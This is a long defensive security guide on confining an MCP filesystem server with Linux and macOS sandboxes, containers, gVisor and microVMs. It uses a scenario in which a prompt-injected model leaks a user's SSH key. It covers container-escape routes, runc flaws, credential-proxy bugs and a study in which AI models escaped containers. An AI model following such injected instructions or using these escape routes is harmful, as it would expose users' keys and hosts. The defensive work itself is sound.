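To open a file, a process writes the path somewhere in its memory and passes the address to the kernel. When Ana's server opens her notes and then her key, the filter might receive this:

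```
notes.txt:  call 257, directory -100, path at 0x7f3a1000, flags 0
SSH key:    call 257, directory -100, path at 0x7f3a1000, flags 0
```

On an ordinary 64-bit PC, 257 is the number for openat, which opens a file, and −100 stands for the current directory. The server has used the same piece of memory for both paths, so the filter can't distinguish the two calls and has to allow both or refuse both. Reading the path wouldn't solve the problem, because another thread could change it after the check, the same kind of race that affects path checks.

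The filter can see the flags, so it could refuse every attempt to open a file for writing. But the newer openat2 call passes its flags in memory, where the filter can't read them, so the filter would have to refuse that call completely. Blocking new user namespaces has the same problem, because the older clone call passes its flags in a register but clone3 passes them in memory. Sandboxes commonly make the kernel report that clone3 doesn't exist, and most programs then fall back to clone.

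A seccomp filter limits how much kernel code a compromised server can reach. A filesystem server doesn't need to mount disks, load kernel modules or trace other processes. If the filter refuses those system calls, an attacker can't use the server to exploit flaws in the code that handles them. The server still has to open, write and rename files, so an attacker can still reach flaws in the kernel code for those operations.

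The seccomp filter should also block io_uring, a Linux interface that lets a process queue file operations in shared memory, because seccomp doesn't check the individual operations in the queue. Landlock does check the files they open, which is another reason to use both.

### AppArmor and SELinux

AppArmor and SELinux are older Linux security systems in which an administrator writes the rules. Ubuntu enables AppArmor by default, and Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux enable SELinux.

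AppArmor decides by path. A profile for Ana's server could allow reading and writing under /home/ana/project and then deny writing under /home/ana/project/.git, an exception that Landlock can't express. SELinux decides by label. Every file carries a label that the filesystem stores with it, every process has one too, and the policy states which process labels may do what to which file labels. The policy could let a process labelled for the file server write to files labelled as project files, while Ana's key has a different label. The two systems give different results when files have several names or move around:

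| Situation | AppArmor | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a hard link to the key | Allows the read, because the path is in the project | Refuses, because the key has the same label under either name |
| Ana moves a private file into the project from elsewhere on the same disk | Allows the read | Normally refuses until someone relabels the file |
| Ana copies a private file into the project | Allows the read | Normally allows it, because the copy takes the project's label |

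SELinux is safer with hard links, but users can be confused when their agent can't read a file in the project folder. The usual fix is to run a command that resets the labels.

Desktop distributions let most programs that a user starts run without a restrictive profile, so enabling either system doesn't protect Ana's key on its own. An administrator has to write a profile for the server. With AppArmor, the launcher can select a named profile for this server alone, whereas a profile attached to the Node.js program file would restrict every Node.js program on the laptop.

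### Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and WASI

Bubblewrap builds a restricted file tree from a single command, without root. This command gives Ana's server roughly the mounts she wants:

```
bwrap --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind /opt/fileserver /opt/fileserver \
  --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
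  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
  /usr/bin/node /opt/fileserver/index.js /home/ana/project
```

Bubblewrap creates new namespaces, including one with no network connection. It also sets no_new_privs and can install a seccomp filter if the user supplies one.

Bubblewrap usually depends on user namespaces, which some administrators block. The patch series *Namespace and capability control* (Salaün, 2026) lists kernel vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2026 that an attacker can exploit only with capabilities gained through a user namespace. Advisories for the 2026 vulnerabilities recommend temporarily disabling unprivileged user namespaces. On a laptop where the administrator has done that, bubblewrap may fail to start, but Landlock still works. The patch series also adds the rules in Landlock's version 12, which let a launcher stop the server from creating namespaces.

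On a Mac, the kernel's sandbox is called Seatbelt, and sandbox-exec starts a program under a Seatbelt profile. The profile lists allowed and denied operations by path, and child processes inherit it. A later rule can override an earlier one, so a profile can make the project writable and .git read-only. Rules have to use real paths. For example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp, so a rule for /tmp alone has no effect on the files there.

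WebAssembly is a portable program format. A program in that format can't make system calls and can only call functions supplied by the runtime, the program that runs it. Under WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, the runtime opens certain directories in advance and gives the program handles to them. The program can open files only relative to those handles, so a path alone gives no access, as with the capabilities that Hardy proposed.

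*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses WASI to test MCP tools before anyone adopts them. Its runtime gives a tool one data directory and selected environment variables, and by default it denies or mediates network access. But a server can only run this way if it is available as WebAssembly or has an adapter. For ordinary servers, the paper recommends an operating-system sandbox such as Docker or bubblewrap. This recommendation applies to the reference filesystem server because it is a Node.js program.

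The WASI runtime is an ordinary process with the rights of the user who started it. If Ana starts it and it has a flaw, a malicious WebAssembly program might be able to read her key, so kernel rules on the runtime are still worthwhile.

### Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime

With Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime (command `srt`), users don't have to write Seatbelt profiles or long bubblewrap commands. The third-party guide *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime* describes it as a research preview aimed at MCP servers. The runtime uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, where it also needs socat and ripgrep. Grida's design guide *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* adds that a Windows version is in alpha.

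Ana can use it by changing the server's entry in her agent application's server list:

```
"command": "srt",
"args": ["node", "/opt/fileserver/index.js", "/home/ana/project"]
```

The application now starts srt, which reads a settings file, builds the sandbox and starts the server inside it. Messages still travel over standard input and output. The limits are in place before any of the server's code runs, so they apply to a malicious server too.

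The default settings wouldn't protect Ana's key. According to the Python Package Index (PyPI) description of a Python tool modelled on the runtime, a program can by default read everything the settings don't deny, but can write only where they allow it. Blocking the network wouldn't protect the key either, because the server can still return it as an ordinary tool result.

Ana should therefore deny reads from her home directory and allow the project again:

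```
"filesystem": {
  "denyRead":   ["/home/ana"],
  "allowRead":  ["/home/ana/project"],
  "allowWrite": ["/home/ana/project"],
  "denyWrite":  ["/home/ana/project/.git"]
},
"network": { "allowedDomains": [], "deniedDomains": [] }
```

This is still weaker than a restricted file tree, because files outside /home/ana stay readable.

The Python tool's description also lists files that cannot be written even in a writable folder. They include shell profiles, editor settings, .git/hooks and .mcp.json, where a project can list MCP servers. Protecting these files blocks several ways to get code executed by writing a file. Ana still needs the entry for the whole .git folder, because Git can also run commands set in its configuration.

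An early flaw affected the network setting shown above. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, the runtime didn't properly enforce network limits when the settings allowed no domains, so a program under the strictest policy could still have network access. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16.

Claude Code uses the same runtime for its own sandbox, but that sandbox doesn't cover Ana's server. Anthropic states that it is off by default and applies only to the shell commands Claude runs and the processes those commands start. Local MCP servers and Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside it. Ana could turn the sandbox on and her filesystem server would still have full access to her home directory. To sandbox the server, she has to wrap its launch command with the runtime herself.

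OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took a similar approach in 2025, using Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. In its usual editing mode, commands could read widely but write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and they had no network access by default. That sandbox was also designed for the commands the model runs, so it may not confine an MCP server that the user adds.

### Sandlock

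Landlock can't make decisions that depend on what a program does while it runs, such as which website it contacts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that divides the work between fixed kernel rules and a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce every rule it can decide in advance, including which folders are readable and writable, which TCP ports are permitted, and which system calls the program never needs. For the remaining decisions, seccomp pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. When the program tries to connect to a server on the internet, the supervisor copies the destination address once, checks its copy, and makes the connection itself. The program can't swap the address after the check, because the kernel never rereads it from the program's memory.

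Ordinary path rules stay in Landlock for the same reason. But the supervisor handles file operations when the user wants a copy-on-write workspace, which gives Ana the benefit of an overlay without any mounts.

Wang and Zheng report these approximate start-up times:

| Sandbox | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, which starts small virtual machines | 100 ms |
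| gVisor, which puts a second kernel between program and host | 200 ms |
| Rootless Docker | 300 ms |

They measured their own tool, and Wang works for the company that publishes it. The Sandlock figure is the median of 20 runs of a trivial command on one computer. They also timed Docker in its ordinary form, with a background service running as root, and found it about 44 times slower, which would be around 260 ms. They don't describe any measurement behind the figures for bubblewrap and rootless Docker. Sandlock plausibly starts much faster than a container, but the claim that it starts five times as fast as bubblewrap needs an independent test.

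Start-up time hardly matters for Ana's server, which starts once and runs for the whole session. It would matter if the server ran each tool call in a new, confined process, which Wang and Zheng suggest as a natural use. A read tool could then run without write access, and a flaw in one tool wouldn't expose the other tools' access rights.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as trying to read a file outside the permitted folders, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. The checks confirm that the rules work in ordinary cases, but they didn't include attempts to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock's threat model excludes kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

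### Older kernels

If the kernel doesn't support a rule that the launcher requests, the launcher can either refuse to start the server or start it without that rule.

Salaün recommends continuing with whatever rules the kernel supports, to protect users as far as possible on any system. Even when Landlock is missing, the sample code in *landlock(7)* prints an error and lets the program run without Landlock rules. Curiosity's C# library silently drops unsupported newer rules by default, according to its *ABI versions* documentation, but a developer can require a minimum version. Sandlock does not start if the ABI version is below 6.

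Continuing with partial protection makes sense for a developer who adds Landlock to a program that people already use without it. Refusing to run would break the program on older systems, and users would probably turn the sandbox off and lose even that protection.

Ana, by contrast, lets the agent read strangers' files because she assumes the kernel is protecting her key. If the launcher silently drops its rules, the agent works as before and she has no reason to suspect a problem. If the launcher refuses to run instead, she gets an error message and perhaps a few minutes' work.

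A launcher can also be too strict. For example, Sandlock's minimum rules out Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6, although version 5 can block access to the key. The minimum should depend on what Ana needs and on her other protections. If the server runs under her own account, she needs version 3 to stop it from emptying her files, version 6 to stop it from killing her other programs, and version 9 if she uses an SSH agent. If it runs as fileserver, ordinary permissions normally prevent all three, and version 2 is enough to block reads while letting the server move files between folders.

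The launcher should not start the server if the kernel doesn't meet that minimum, and it should use newer rules where the kernel supports them. A version check wouldn't catch a mistake like the Sandbox Runtime's network flaw, so the launcher should also test the sandbox before starting the server. It should try to open a harmless file outside the project from inside the sandbox, and stop if the file opens.

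## Containers and virtual machines

Ana could set up mounts, a separate account and a system-call filter by hand, but container software such as Docker applies most of these limits with one command. These limits all depend on the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine gives the server its own kernel.

### The parts of a container

VMware describes a Linux container as a combination of settings for several kernel features. The kernel has no single object called a container. Namespaces give the container's processes their own view of files, process ids and the network. Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources those processes use. The container also starts without most of root's capabilities, and a seccomp filter blocks some system calls.

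A program called the container runtime applies these settings and then starts the server. Docker's default runtime is runc. The running server is an ordinary process on the host, and its system calls go directly to the host's kernel.

Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of the protection:

| Part | Docker's default | With `--privileged` |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Separate files, process ids and network, but no user namespace | Unchanged |
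| Capabilities | A short list, with the rest dropped | All of them |
| System-call filter | Blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls | Off |
| AppArmor or SELinux | A default profile or label, if the host uses one | Off |
| Devices | A few harmless ones | Every device on the host |
| Control groups | One group per container, with no memory or processor limit | Same, but the container can change the settings |

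Docker's command-line documentation warns that a privileged container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and can obtain a root shell on the host. The `--privileged` option exists for special cases such as running Docker inside Docker, and a filesystem server never needs it. If Ana used it to get rid of a permission error, root in the container could read her SSH key from the laptop's disk device, even though she had shared only her project folder.

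Docker's default filter refuses every system call that isn't on a list of permitted ones. The list excludes calls that mount filesystems or load kernel modules. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective" because it has to let most programs work. Docker also removes calls from the list after researchers find flaws in the kernel code behind them. It blocks io_uring because attackers could use its flaws to break out of containers, and it blocks sockets that give access to the kernel's cryptographic functions because of a 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-31431. An old version of Docker has an old filter, so Ana has to update Docker as well as the kernel.

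### A restricted container with resource limits

This command starts Ana's server with much tighter settings than the defaults. It assumes that she has built an image named fileserver and given host user 1001 access to the project:

```
docker run --rm -i \
  --user 1001:1001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=100m --network none \
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
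  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/project,dst=/home/ana/project \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/project/.git,dst=/home/ana/project/.git,readonly \
  fileserver /home/ana/project
```

The fifth line sets the resource limits. If the server exceeds 512 MB of memory, the kernel normally kills a process in the container. The server can use at most one processor core and have at most 100 processes and threads at once. According to Docker, control groups stop a single container from bringing down the machine, but they don't protect one container's data from another container.

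These limits also matter for a steered server. An attacker could instruct the model to search every file repeatedly or to write one enormous file. The memory and processor limits contain most of the harm from repeated searches, but they don't cap the size of files on disk, so the server could still fill Ana's disk through the project folder. A disk quota for user 1001, the account that owns the reference server's saved files, would prevent this.

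### Mistakes in the configuration

An attacker running code in a container can reach the host through a configuration mistake or a flaw in the runtime or kernel. Configuration mistakes are the easiest to exploit because they require no software flaw. If Ana mounts her whole home directory, including her key, in the container, only file permissions still protect the key.

The worst thing to share with a container is the socket that controls Docker's background service. The service normally runs as root, and Docker warns that anyone who controls it can start a container with the host's entire filesystem mounted and change any file in it.

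Access to the Docker socket is also a risk outside the container. If Ana's agent application starts the server with `docker run`, her account normally needs this access, and every other program she runs then has it too. A line that the model adds to her build script could then use the socket to gain root's rights. She can avoid this by using rootless Podman or by writing a sudo rule that permits only this `docker run` command.

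### The runc flaws of November 2025

The runtime is vulnerable while it sets up a container, because it uses the host's privileges on files that an attacker may control. Sarai, a SUSE engineer who helps maintain runc, disclosed three such flaws in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), each of which allows a complete escape from the container. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) lists the same three and attributes one to an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw.

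In each case, an attacker could redirect a path that runc was about to use, so that runc mounted or wrote to the wrong file. The reference filesystem server can similarly open the wrong file if someone swaps in a link after the path check. The redirected path could lead to kernel control files in /proc, though not directly to Ana's documents. Some of these files affect the whole machine, and writing to those can crash the host or run a program with full rights on it.

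Sarai's advisory assesses the possible protections separately for each flaw:

| Flaw | What an attacker could redirect | Non-root user in the container | User namespace | AppArmor or SELinux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | The device file that runc uses to cover sensitive kernel files | Helps | Helps | Docker's AppArmor profile helps, SELinux doesn't |
| CVE-2025-52565 | The container's console | Helps | Helps | SELinux's default policy helps, the usual AppArmor profile doesn't |
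| CVE-2025-52881 | Settings that runc itself writes | Not listed as a protection | Not listed as a protection | Neither stops the full attack |

Running as a non-root user helps with the first two because the host's root owns the control files, so the kernel refuses the write. Ana also has to set no_new_privs, as her command does, or a setuid program in the container could restore root's rights. A user namespace works for the same reason as a non-root user, provided that the host's root is not mapped into it.

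With the third flaw, runc itself makes the redirected writes, and it normally runs as root regardless of the container's user. Sarai recommends rootless containers for this flaw because runc then lacks the rights to make most of those writes. An attacker can also use the flaw to disable AppArmor and SELinux for the container, so neither is reliable protection against the other two flaws.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, published a shorter summary, *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). It recommends user namespaces and non-root users without saying which flaws they address, so a reader could wrongly conclude that these measures stop all three.

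User namespaces have a good record against container escapes in general. In *Towards Improving Container Security*, user namespaces stopped seven of nine escape exploits that relied on parts of the host leaking into the container.

The attacks require someone to start a container with a custom mount configuration, and Sarai writes that people who don't run untrusted images aren't exposed. A steered server in a running container can't start such a container by itself. But Dockerfiles, the scripts from which Docker builds images, can also request custom mounts. If Ana's downloaded project includes a malicious Dockerfile, or the model writes one, she could trigger an attack by building an image from it with an old version of runc.

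Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 fix the flaws. Linux distributions often add such fixes to older versions, so Ana should check her distribution's security notice as well as the version number. According to Sarai, two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws, so switching runtimes wouldn't have solved the problem.

The patched runc relies on openat2, which can fail if another process renames files at the same time. Runc first retried up to 32 times, but some vendors still saw containers fail to start. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3%, then added more retries and could no longer reproduce the error in over 50,000 tests. Developers who use openat2 to fix a filesystem server's path check should include retries too.

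### The shared kernel

Even with correct settings and a patched runtime, a container relies on the host's kernel to enforce all its restrictions. An attacker who gains control of the kernel can ignore them, read Ana's key and change anything on the laptop.

The filter makes this harder, but Docker's default filter still permits more than 250 system calls. The remaining option is to put something between the server and the host's kernel.

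### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, puts a second kernel between the server and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that carries out most Linux system calls itself. When Ana's server asks to open a file, gVisor receives the request. It needs the host's kernel for some of the work, but its own seccomp filter limits it to a small set of calls.

An attacker running code in the server would first have to take over gVisor, then find a flaw in the host's kernel that is reachable through the few system calls gVisor can make to it. Taking over gVisor is harder than taking over many C programs because Google wrote it in Go, which prevents many common memory errors.

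gVisor slows programs most when they access files. In its original design, a separate host process opened each file and passed the handle to gVisor, so every open required an exchange between two processes. Since 2023, gVisor has by default opened files itself, relative to directory handles that the host process supplies. This is faster, but gVisor must still check whether programs on the host have changed a shared folder. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying agents, simple system calls take about twice as long under gVisor, and work that opens and closes many files can take up to 200 times as long.

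How much Ana notices the slowdown depends on the task. If opening each file took an extra 0.1 milliseconds, a search through 20,000 files would take two extra seconds. Reading a single file would feel no different, since the model takes far longer to decide what to do next. Installing many software packages would be much more annoying, and it might fail if a program needed a system call that gVisor doesn't support.

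### MicroVMs

A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, which makes it small and quick to start. Amazon developed Firecracker, which runs microVMs using KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. A hypervisor is the software that keeps a virtual machine separate from the host. Kata Containers runs ordinary container images inside a virtual machine, and can use Firecracker or a similar program such as Cloud Hypervisor. The hosting company Northflank uses Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor.

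If the server runs in a microVM, a kernel flaw gives the attacker control of the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in KVM or in the program that simulates the devices. Let H be the event that an attacker finds a usable flaw in the host's kernel from inside a container. Let G be the same event for the guest kernel, and V the event that the attacker finds a usable flaw in the hypervisor or its devices. The chances of an escape are then

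container: P(H)

microVM: P(G ∩ V) ≤ P(V).

The microVM is safer as long as V is less likely than H, even if the guest kernel is certain to fail. One reason to expect this is that operating system kernels typically expose more code to attack than hypervisors do, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that runs government research centres.

There is some evidence that virtual machines don't always isolate better than containers. A blog at Hansen Partnership reports how much of the host's kernel code ran during the same tests under different kinds of isolation. Nabla, a container runtime that allows only a handful of system calls, used less of that code than the hypervisor-based alternative in every test. Hypervisors are harder to measure because some of their work happens in separate host processes, and the amount of code that runs is only a rough guide to how many exploitable flaws it has. Nabla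 also needs specially built programs. The result is a good argument for very strict system call filters, but it doesn't apply to a standard Docker container, whose filter is much looser.

Docker Desktop on a Mac or Windows computer runs containers in a virtual machine, so a kernel flaw first exposes that virtual machine, along with all the other containers in it and every folder the user has shared.

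### Getting the project into a virtual machine

The guest kernel can't access Ana's files until something on the host provides them. With a live share, a program on the host opens files for the virtual machine on request. Kata normally uses virtio-fs for this. Ana sees the agent's changes immediately, but opening a file involves both the host program and the guest kernel, which again slows down work with many small files.

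The program that shares a host folder with the virtual machine runs with host permissions, so it is part of the sandbox boundary. It has to keep every request inside that folder, and the folder should contain only what the agent needs. Claude Cowork's virtual machine offered little protection once an attacker became root in it, because the host had shared its whole disk.

The alternative is to copy the project onto a virtual disk and attach that to the virtual machine. The guest kernel then handles the files, so operations on small files run much faster than through a live share. Firecracker supports virtual disks but not live folder sharing. Ana has to copy the results back afterwards and can review them then. If she mounts the disk on the host while the virtual machine is using it, two kernels can write to it at once, which will damage an ordinary filesystem.

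A virtual machine's disk can still be dangerous after the machine stops. If an attacker controlled the guest kernel, the disk may contain malformed data designed to exploit the host's filesystem code when the host mounts it. Using a fresh virtual machine to read the disk and send the individual files to the host avoids that risk.

### Whether a careful container is enough

Docker describes its containers as "quite secure" by default, especially if the programs inside run without root privileges. It also warns that the default capabilities and mounts may not isolate a container completely, particularly if the kernel has a flaw.

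The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove network access and other rights that the program doesn't need. It considers standard containers generally not a strong security boundary on their own, because they rely on the kernel for separation. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports this position from the NCSC's container guidance, published on 2 February 2024 (LexisNexis, 2024), and its earlier advice on cloud services.

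Microsoft makes a similar distinction for Windows containers, saying that only those isolated by a hypervisor provide a security boundary, according to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that containers separate tasks but don't necessarily provide full security isolation. LXC, another container system, has a narrower policy. According to Sarai, it treats containers without user namespaces as fundamentally insecure, so LXC's developers don't count escapes from them as security flaws.

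Docker and the NCSC disagree less than they appear to, because they address different situations. Docker is describing ordinary applications, whose code determines which system calls they make. The NCSC's cloud advice must cover customers who share a machine and can run any code they like, so one customer's escape may expose the others. Ana is the only user of her laptop, but an escape would still be serious for her because her key is on the host.

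The main argument for a carefully maintained container is that its owner can fix configuration mistakes and patch known flaws. Ana would still be exposed to unknown flaws, and to known ones during the days or weeks before she installs each patch. Those delays are becoming more dangerous because an attack no longer requires a person with rare skills. In tests with known weaknesses deliberately left in, Marchand and colleagues found that AI models could often escape from containers, and the strongest model succeeded at least once on every task.

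### The same container around two servers

Suppose Ana's laptop has an unpatched kernel flaw. To exploit it, an attacker has to run a program that makes several system calls in an exact order, and Docker's filter allows all of them. Ana uses the restricted container from the command above for two different servers.

The first server can only read and write files. The model follows the attacker's sentence in the project, so the attacker can choose paths and file contents, but the server's code determines which system calls it makes and in what order. The attacker can get the server to save the exploit program in the project folder, but nothing in the container will run it. The attacker therefore can't exploit the kernel flaw unless a program on the host, such as Ana's build script, runs the file.

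The second server also has a tool that runs commands. The model now saves the same program and asks the server to run it. The program makes the calls, takes control of the host's kernel and reads Ana's key. The mounts, account and dropped capabilities are unchanged, but they no longer help because the kernel was enforcing them.

In a microVM containing only the project, the second server's exploit would take over the guest kernel, but the attacker would find no key there. To reach the host, the attacker would need another flaw in the hypervisor or its devices. gVisor would stop the exploit as written, because gVisor, rather than the flawed kernel, would handle the system calls.

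The first server stays in the safer category only as long as no attacker can run code in it. If it converts images or PDFs, a flaw in the conversion library might let a crafted file run code in the server, giving the attacker the same power as with the second server. A malicious server has that power from the start. Ana should therefore use gVisor or a microVM for any server that runs commands or comes from a developer she doesn't trust. A server from a trusted developer that only reads and writes files can reasonably stay in the restricted container, as long as she keeps the kernel and Docker up to date.

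## What lies outside the sandbox: other tools, credentials, network and host services

Suppose Ana runs her filesystem server in a restricted container that holds only her project. Her agent application also has a shell tool, which runs commands on the laptop under her account. If the model follows the attacker's sentence, it can use the shell tool to print her SSH key. The key then enters the model's context even though the container works as configured, because the shell tool runs outside the container.

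### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles include complete mediation, the rule that a system must check every access to every object. For an agent, this means that a sandbox limits an effect only if every route to that effect passes through it. Let R(e) be the set of routes by which the agent can bring about an effect e, and let M be the set of routes that the sandbox controls. The sandbox can prevent e only if

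R(e) ⊆ M.

Here are the routes to Ana's key:

| Route | Where it runs | Does the container control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filesystem server | In the container | Yes |
| Shell tool | On the laptop, as Ana | No |
| The agent application's own file tools | In the application, as Ana | No |
| Another local MCP server, such as a Git server | On the laptop, as Ana | No |
| A host service that the filesystem server can contact | On the laptop, sometimes as root | Only if the container blocks the connection |

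A single "No" exposes the key, even if Ana tightens the container further. She has to remove the other tools or confine them too.

An instruction to the model doesn't count as control over a route. *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* (Oliveira and Fiser, 2025), from the security company Trend Micro, reports read-only features in 6,032 of about 22,000 MCP server repositories. Some of these features relied on the model to obey the restriction, so a model that ignored the tool's description could still write.

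A sandbox can also leave a second route open to a folder that it appears to protect. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) reports that in Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, a host folder that the operator had attached read-only was still writable through another path inside the virtual machine.

### Confining each server or the whole agent

Let Aᵢ be the set of files that tool i can access. The agent as a whole can access

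A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

Confining the filesystem server shrinks only one of these sets. If Ana instead puts the application and all its tools inside one boundary that exposes only the files in S, the union stays within S. This remains true if she adds another tool later, provided it also runs inside the boundary.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested agents that take both approaches. All four are general-purpose assistants that users contact through chat services and extend with third-party "skills". IronClaw runs each tool in a WebAssembly sandbox, except those it calls through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts a whole copy of another assistant, OpenClaw, in a container with a filtered network. The fourth, Nanobot, is a small assistant with an optional sandbox, which the team switched on.

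The team ran 16 attacks in virtual machines and monitored the effects from the kernel. They gave each attack up to three tries and counted it as successful if one worked. These five results bear most directly on a sandbox's boundary:

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read secrets from environment variables | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Collect stored credentials | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
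| Change the agent's configuration | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Fetch any web address | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |
| Send messages to outsiders | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw and 11 worked on NemoClaw. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a wrapper, so the wrapper probably accounts for most of that difference. Only seven attacks worked on IronClaw, but four others didn't apply to it, partly because it has fewer features. The totals therefore don't show which approach is better. The attacks also came from chat partners and malicious skills, so they are weak evidence about IronClaw's gap for MCP servers, which is what would matter to Ana.

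The union above is a stronger reason to confine the whole agent than these counts are. Ana may forget a tool, or an update may add one. But the agent application needs a key for the model provider's service and a network connection to reach it. If the filesystem server is inside the same boundary as the application, a compromised server may be able to use that key and connection.

Ana should therefore put one boundary around the whole agent and a tighter one around the filesystem server inside it. Landlock makes this fairly easy, because a process can add restrictions but never remove them.

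Ana also has to check which processes run inside the outer boundary. Docker warns that Docker Sandboxes runs local MCP servers on the host, outside the virtual machine and with host permissions, and advises users to treat them as trusted. If she registered her filesystem server there, the agent would run in a microVM, but the server could still open her key. She may not need the server in that setup, because the agent can already edit the shared project folder with its own tools. If she keeps it, she has to confine it separately on the host.

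Until November 2025, instructions hidden in a Docker image's description could lead the MCP tools of Ask Gordon, Docker's assistant, to act with the user's Docker privileges, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Ask Gordon AI Flaw Allowing Code Execution* (2026).

### What a server inherits at launch

A new Linux process inherits its parent's user id, a copy of the parent's environment variables, and any open file handles that the parent hasn't marked for closing.

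**Environment variables** are named settings, and developers often keep API keys in them. If Ana sets a cloud key in a terminal and starts her agent application there, the application may pass the key on to the filesystem server. Some applications pass only a short list of variables, but Ana can enforce her own list in the server's configuration:

```
"command": "/usr/bin/env",
"args": ["-i", "PATH=/usr/bin", "HOME=/tmp",
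         "/opt/launch/fileserver"]
```

The -i option starts with an empty environment and adds only the two variables listed. With HOME set to /tmp, libraries that look for settings in the home directory find an empty folder. The launcher on the last line sets up the sandbox and starts the server.

The server also needs its own /proc, as listed in the mount table, because a server running as Ana could use the host's /proc to read the environment variables of her other programs.

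**Open file handles** keep working inside the sandbox, so the launcher should close all except 0, 1 and 2 (standard input, output and error), which the server needs for its messages and logs. On Linux 5.9 and later, a single call to close_range can close every handle from 3 upward. Node.js and Python normally don't pass on other handles, but the agent application may be written in another language.

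**Credential files** are an obvious target for malware. Docker describes malicious npm packages that used coding agents already installed on the machine to search for .env files, SSH keys, cloud settings, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. A file tree that contains only the project excludes all of these except any stored in the project.

The filesystem server needs no credentials, but other servers may, and building a key into a container image is a bad way to provide one. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment at Stony Brook University in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis planted decoy keys in 300 public images. In the first round, which covered 100 images, bots used more than half of the Amazon cloud keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes.

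A private image wouldn't attract these bots, but anyone who obtained a copy could extract the key. Limiting what a key can do also helps. The bots never used tokens on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys that had restricted permissions. Oliveira and Fiser recommend giving each server its own short-lived credentials, limited to the operations it needs.

### Credentials that stay outside

A sandbox can also keep the real key outside and let the agent use it indirectly. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds the key to outgoing web requests, so the key never enters the virtual machine. The proxy must then add the key to the right requests and no others.

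A flaw in that decision, CVE-2026-136998, exposed developers' keys without breaking the virtual machine's isolation. Peyton Kennedy, who found it, describes in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* how a developer could approve a third-party agent kit (a packaged agent configuration) and later receive an update that sent the real key to an attacker. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that Docker Sandboxes recorded the approved destinations but didn't check them again on later runs. The logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to the request.

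The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Anyone who used third-party kits on an affected version should still update, review the approvals and replace any key that may have leaked.

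The principle of complete mediation applies to this mistake too. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result must be updated whenever permissions change. Here the kit's destination changed but the developer's approval did not. The proxy should have checked the destination against the approval every time it added the key.

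Even a correct proxy lets code in the sandbox use the key for any request the proxy permits. The same is true of an SSH agent. Docker notes that Docker Sandboxes forwards the host's SSH agent into the virtual machine if the host's SSH_AUTH_SOCK variable is set. An attacker inside might then be able to log in to Ana's other machines while the sandbox is running. If the agent doesn't need SSH, Ana should unset the variable before she starts the sandbox.

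### The Docker socket and other local services

If Ana mounts Docker's control socket, usually /var/run/docker.sock, in the filesystem server's container, a compromised server can take control of the laptop without exploiting a kernel flaw. It can request another container that shares the host's folders from Docker's background service. That service runs outside the sandbox, so the limits set by the server's mounts, account and system-call filter don't apply to it. Membership of the "docker" group gives an account access to the socket, and security guidance reproduced in Tenable's *1.6 Only allow trusted users to control Docker daemon* treats that membership as equivalent to full root rights.

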